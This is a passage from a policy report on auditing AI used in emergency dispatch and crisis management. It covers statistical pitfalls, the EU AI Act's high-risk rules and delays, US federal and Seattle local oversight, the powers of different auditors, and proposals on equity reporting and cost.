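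Checking many groups increases the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and no real differences exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. If the result for one group is surprising, the auditor should therefore test it again on new calls before anyone redesigns the system.

### Callers who disappear from the data

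The calculations so far assume that the service knows what happened to every caller, which is rarely true. The Rieti database records only ambulance missions, so it omits callers whom an operator turned away. Seattle's fire department doesn't follow the callers it transfers to its nurse line.

Missing outcomes can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a service diverts 1,000 callers from each of two districts. It later traces 950 people in the first district and 600 in the second, and finds that 2% of those traced in each had needed an ambulance. The districts look equal. But depending on how many of the untraced callers needed an ambulance, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to 6.9% in the first district and from 1.2% to 41.2% in the second. These extremes are unlikely, but people may be untraceable because they died, moved into care or had no phone, so they may well have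 done worse than those traced.

The service can trace a random sample of the missing people instead of all of them. If it concentrates on tracing a random 100 of the 400 missing people in the second district, and finds that five of them had needed an ambulance, it can estimate that about 20 of the 400 did. The district's rate would then be 3.2% instead of 2%. Where the law and the hospitals allow it, the service can find many of these people without contacting them by using links to hospital records, death records and later emergency calls.

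Gaps in the data can also make a system worse over time. Zhao notes that giving a group fewer resources can reduce the benefit observed in that group, which then seems to justify giving it even less. If software sends few ambulances to a neighbourhood, the records will contain few patients saved by crews there, and the next version may learn that ambulances do little good there.

A service can break this cycle by sending an ambulance to a small random share of the callers whom the software would divert. Crews then record how ill these patients are, which the service would otherwise not learn. A service that diverts 10,000 callers a year and checks one in 50 would need 200 ambulance journeys. Even if none of those 200 patients needed an ambulance, the true share of diverted callers who need one could be as high as 1.5%, or 150 people a year.

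## Who is obliged to audit, and with what powers?

Few services are likely to volunteer to send 200 ambulances a year to check their own software, because they would have to pay for the journeys and might discover that they have been leaving sick people at home. Whether anyone can require these checks depends on where the services are and, to a surprising extent, on how they classify their own software.

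### What Europe counts as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Three groups on its list matter for emergencies:

- systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch first responders or set their priority, or triage emergency patients;
- safety components of critical infrastructure, meaning road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity;
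- systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare.

The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, not systems that follow rules written entirely by people. It therefore probably doesn't cover a barrier that closes at a fixed water level, and it might not cover a handwritten formula like Tarnside's.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would classify software as high-risk if it listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency, even though the call-taker still decides. They would exclude software that only transcribes the call. They would also exclude general flood or fire forecasts, unless the purpose is to decide when or where crews go.

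In the draft's wildfire examples, the difference between a high-risk tool and an exempt one is small. A tool that predicts a fire's path and clearly recommends where to send staff is high-risk. A tool that interprets weather data to help decide where firefighters should wait is exempt if analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the result. If a learned model chose the post for Tarnside's spare crew and the crew simply went there, the model would probably be high-risk. Its supplier might claim the exemption by adding a "confirm" button for the night manager. That claim should fail if the manager almost always presses it, because the Act reserves the exemption for systems that do not materially influence the decision. To check this, somebody would have to count how often the manager disagrees.

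The European Commission reads the infrastructure entry narrowly. In its reading, the entry applies only to operators that a government has formally identified as critical, and only to AI that directly protects people or property from physical harm. AI that only makes a network cheaper or more efficient is excluded. "Water" means drinking water and waste water. Software that closes a storm barrier to protect a whole city might not count, even though software that links water levels to locks to protect road traffic would.

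The Act also treats only some relief-payment software as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, lists software that ranks people's applications for income support as high-risk, because the ranking affects when they get the money. Software that assesses claims from companies is outside that entry. A European version of the American hospital relief formula would therefore probably be outside it too, however much it affected patients. SAPEA points out that the Act also does not apply when a government handles a crisis, such as a terrorist attack, as a matter of national security.

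The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Type of system | Duties begin |
|---|---|
| Uses on the high-risk list, including emergency calls and dispatch | December 2, 2027 |
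| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Some triage software is a medical device, so the duties could start eight months apart for two tools that do similar work in the same control room. The duties apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

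One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Commission requested them in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament.

The classification guidelines are also unsettled. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* says that the Commission took comments on the draft until July 23, 2026, and planned to adopt a final version afterwards. The Commission must also assess every year whether the list needs changing, and it could propose adding flood barriers at each review.

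### Does any duty reach the objective?

Suppose Tarnside were in the EU and used a high-risk learned model to place its crews. The main duties would produce the following.

| Duty | Who has it | What it would reveal at Tarnside |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risks throughout the system's life | Supplier | The danger to valley patients, if the supplier foresees it |
| Technical documentation | Supplier | What the model maximises |
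| Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Supplier and service | Where the model posted the crew each night |
| Human oversight | Supplier and service | Who can move the crew, and whether they understand the model |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Service | Which groups the model could harm, and how they can complain |

Before first using the system, a public service must complete the rights assessment and send the results to the regulator. Operators of critical infrastructure are exempt, so a grid company could automate its choice of which districts lose power without assessing the effect on residents' rights.

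The documentation duty addresses the objective most directly. The supplier has to state what it designed the system to "optimise for" and how much the different parameters matter. At Tarnside, any regulator who asked would see the eight-minute count and the weight on empty driving. That would be a real improvement, because an engineer chose that weight and never recorded it.

But the Act doesn't require anyone to show that the supplier chose the right objective. The supplier has to test the system against metrics that suit the system's intended purpose. If that purpose is to reach as many urgent calls as possible within eight minutes, the model can pass every test while keeping the crew in the town. The rights assessment might expose the problem, because it has to name the people at risk, but the service writes the assessment itself.

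The supplier's documentation may also omit the parts of the objective that the supplier didn't write. For example, a manager can raise the cut-off for urgent calls after the purchase, and a ministry can exempt distant addresses. The regulator can ask for the documentation, but the public has no general right to read it.

Suppliers of emergency-dispatch systems normally certify their own compliance, without an outside check before the sale. SAPEA found that many tools in use or on trial in crisis management do not yet meet the Act's standards. Their documentation is often informal or proprietary, and their human oversight, including how it is tested under stress, is inconsistent. SAPEA relied on expert judgement and did not count the tools, so its finding supports concern about the field more than a conclusion about any particular product.

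### Federal rules that stop at the city limits

In the United States, the nearest equivalent is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for government decisions that seriously affect matters such as people's safety, rights or access to services. AI that performs safety-critical functions in dams, power grids or emergency services is presumed to be high-impact.

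Before using such a system, a federal agency must test it in realistic conditions and write an impact assessment that covers its purpose, data, costs and likely effects. Someone who did not help develop the system must review it. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by explaining in writing why meeting it would increase risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work.

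Federal agencies also publish inventories of their AI. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory has included software that FEMA uses to search aerial images for damaged buildings, so that analysts can concentrate on the buildings most likely to be damaged. Whether this use is high-impact depends on the meaning of "principal basis". If analysts check every building that the software flags, FEMA could argue that people make the decision. But a damaged house that the software misses may never reach an analyst, and the software's output would then have been decisive for the owner. An inventory entry describes a system's purpose and output, but it does not have to give the threshold at which a house counts as damaged.

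None of this binds a city's 911 centre, because the memorandum governs federal agencies' use of AI, while cities, counties and states run the call centres and buy their software. FEMA offers them guidance. In *Why Emergency Management's AI Adoption Needs Equity Auditing Requirements*, published in Disaster Recovery Journal, the paramedic Emily James writes that this guidance covers accuracy, data governance and staff training, but does not require equity audits or separate results for different groups.

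### Seattle decides for itself

Local law can fill the gap. Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance requires departments to get the city council's approval before they deploy technology that monitors people in ways that raise concerns about civil liberties or social justice, but the fire department never submitted its call-analysis software for approval. A spokesperson said the software was not surveillance technology because it does not store call audio or identify individual callers, according to The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*.

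No court has ruled on the question, so the department may be right about the law. But both of its reasons concern privacy, while the main danger to a caller is that a prompt sends them to a nurse when they need an ambulance. That danger is the same whether or not anyone keeps the recording. The city had already treated the department's older dispatch software as surveillance technology, although the newer software has more influence on whether a caller gets an ambulance.

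Because the department made this decision without telling the public, nobody outside could contest it for more than two years. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told reporters that people the system wrongly diverts from 911 have a right to know how it happened. In the Tech Policy Lab's *TPL leaders weigh in on Seattle's AI use in 911 calls* (2026), his colleague Jevan Hutson said that he was not categorically against using AI on these calls but that "the governance is not matching the stakes". Franziska Roesner, a computer security researcher there, said it was unclear whether the system was good or bad.

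A full review under the ordinance would have let the public comment, but it might not have settled Roesner's doubt, because a surveillance law focuses on recordings and identities. The council could have approved the software with strict rules on storing audio without ever asking how many diverted callers had needed an ambulance.

The European rules would treat the same software differently. It closely matches the European Commission's example of a tool that listens to emergency calls and assists the call-taker, and its classification does not depend on how much audio it stores. Once the duties take effect, the service would also have to tell callers about the software.

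In Europe, a supplier that thinks its emergency software qualifies for an exemption can classify it as not high-risk, but it must write down its reasons before selling the system and show them to a regulator on request. Seattle could adopt a stronger version of this rule by publishing every decision that a technology falls outside the ordinance. That would take a page or two per system, and it would have allowed the council to disagree in 2023.

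### What four kinds of auditor can do

| Auditor | What it can compel | When it usually arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | Evidence from its own staff, and from suppliers if the contract allows | Before launch or at any time afterwards | It may not want to find a problem |
| A public auditor | Records and answers from public bodies | Months or years after launch | It can usually recommend changes but not order them |
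| A regulator | Documents, tests and corrections from those it regulates | After a complaint or incident, or sometimes before launch | It can enforce only the rules it has |
| An inquiry or court | Documents and sworn evidence; a court can also order compensation | After people have died or lost property | It is too late for those victims |

The agency is the only auditor that can prevent the first mistake, and it knows its own operations best. Its power over a supplier depends mostly on their contract. If the contract doesn't give the agency the model's weights, the logs and the right to rerun the model, the agency may have to buy them later, when the supplier has little reason to agree.

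Public auditors are relatively independent. A city auditor can usually see a fire department's records and publish its findings, which can embarrass the department into acting. But a private supplier may refuse to hand over its code, and an auditor with a small staff has to choose between auditing ambulance software and auditing the city's other services.

European regulators will have the strongest powers over working systems. They can demand a supplier's documentation and training data, and its source code if nothing else will show whether the system complies. They can also order corrections or take a system off the market. If a system causes a death, the supplier generally has to report the death within ten days of learning of it. But a regulator can act on such a report only if somebody connects the death to the software, which a service will rarely do if it doesn't follow up diverted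 callers.

Texas corrected the objective for its power cuts by law, but only after hundreds of people had died. After the cold front of February 2011, federal investigators recommended that power companies prepare their plants for winter. Companies did not have to comply, and plants froze again in 2021. Texas then passed a law directing its regulators to designate critical gas facilities, which changed the list that utilities use to choose whose power to cut.

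An inquiry or a court can often investigate more thoroughly than anyone else because it can compel witnesses to answer. The Wivenhoe inquiry could compare the engineers' later account with the records from the flood. But it reported 14 months after the flood, and the courts took another decade. According to The Next Web, Pamela Hogan's estate overcame an attempt to dismiss its case against Seattle only in 2026, four years after her call. A settlement can also end a case before the public learns what happened.

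Courts can act only when a victim knows that something went wrong. Disaster Recovery Journal makes this point with a comparison to lending, where a bank that refuses a loan sends the applicant a letter. Patients get no such notice when an algorithm moves the nearest ambulance across town.

Investigators who arrive late also depend on earlier records. Under Europe's six-month minimum for keeping logs, a service could delete its logs long before an inquiry like the one into Wivenhoe Dam reported, unless it knew it had to preserve them. A minimum of several years would be more sensible for emergency systems.

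### Proposals

James describes a county whose new positioning software improves the average response time while waits grow in a poor district that was already slow. She proposes three minimum standards for emergency AI:

- Agencies would report outcomes separately by place, income, race and main language.
- Before launch, they would audit the training data, for instance by comparing past response times across income groups and listing the people whom the data omit.
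- Affected communities would be told how AI influences decisions about them and get a formal way to object.

Separate reporting would expose the failure she describes, which an average hides. County commissioners would at least know that they had a choice to make, though they couldn't tell from the figures which patients should have priority.

James argues that such reporting is "not technically demanding" but politically demanding. That is fair for response times, which agencies already record. It is too optimistic for serious errors, where a small district may need more than a decade of calls to detect a difference, and for callers whom nobody followed up. Her standards also don't require an agency to publish the objective. An audit of the training data could find nothing wrong with a model whose weights give too little priority to a rural valley, so the assessment before launch should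 also cover the formula.

SAPEA comes closer to addressing the objective by advising authorities to set thresholds, priorities and loss functions (formulas that score how bad each error is) before a crisis, independently of the tool that will apply them. It cites the trial of Italian scientists after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake as a warning against confusing an uncertain forecast with a decision about what to do. It also suggests a European toolkit for checking crisis AI, with compliance checks before launch and stress tests afterwards.

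Setting the rules in advance makes it possible to identify who chose them, but the rules can still be wrong, as the operators of Wivenhoe Dam found with a manual that ranked their goals. Authorities also need a way to change a bad rule during a crisis. Stanford replaced its vaccine formula within a week, and a strict ban on changes would have kept medical residents at the back of the queue. It would be better to require a named official to approve any change and record the reason.

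### Cost, delay and privacy

Every proposal adds work for services that are already short-staffed. Ramos describes 911 centres with high turnover, rising call volumes and exhausted dispatchers. If an audit takes a dispatcher off the phones, callers wait longer.

Delaying a tool can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new tool would save four lives a year if it works, and a review postpones it by six months. Two people would then die whom the tool would have saved. But the tool might instead have a flaw that kills ten people a year and takes two years to discover, and the review would catch half of such flaws. On these invented figures, the review saves more lives than the delay loses only if the chance of a flaw is above one in six. If the review takes three months, that threshold falls to one in 11. Auditors therefore have reason to work quickly. A service can save time by running the software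 on live calls with its output hidden while staff are still training, and then introducing it in stages, as Ramos recommends.

The privacy objection is strongest for small groups of callers. Dispatchers don't usually ask people for their race or income, and they might hesitate to call if dispatchers did. Auditors can use figures for the caller's neighbourhood instead, but these are a poor guide to any one caller. If a district reports one serious error among two callers who speak a rare language, neighbours may be able to identify the patient. Withholding results for groups of fewer than ten callers prevents this, but it also hides the groups most likely to be overlooked. One compromise is to give an independent auditor the full records and publish results only for the larger groups.

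Much of an audit's cost is fixed, which is a further problem for small agencies. A $100,000 audit costs 20 cents a call for a service with 500,000 calls a year and $20 a call for one with 5,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Omnibus simplifies paperwork for smaller companies. Small public ambulance services may not benefit, because they are not companies.

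Agencies that buy the same product could share the cost of testing it, and the AI Act already lets a service rely on an earlier rights assessment of a similar use. A shared audit can't cover the settings that each agency chooses, such as its cut-offs, exemptions and waiting posts. But a small service could list those settings in a few days, with a name and a reason beside each one, without access to the supplier's code.
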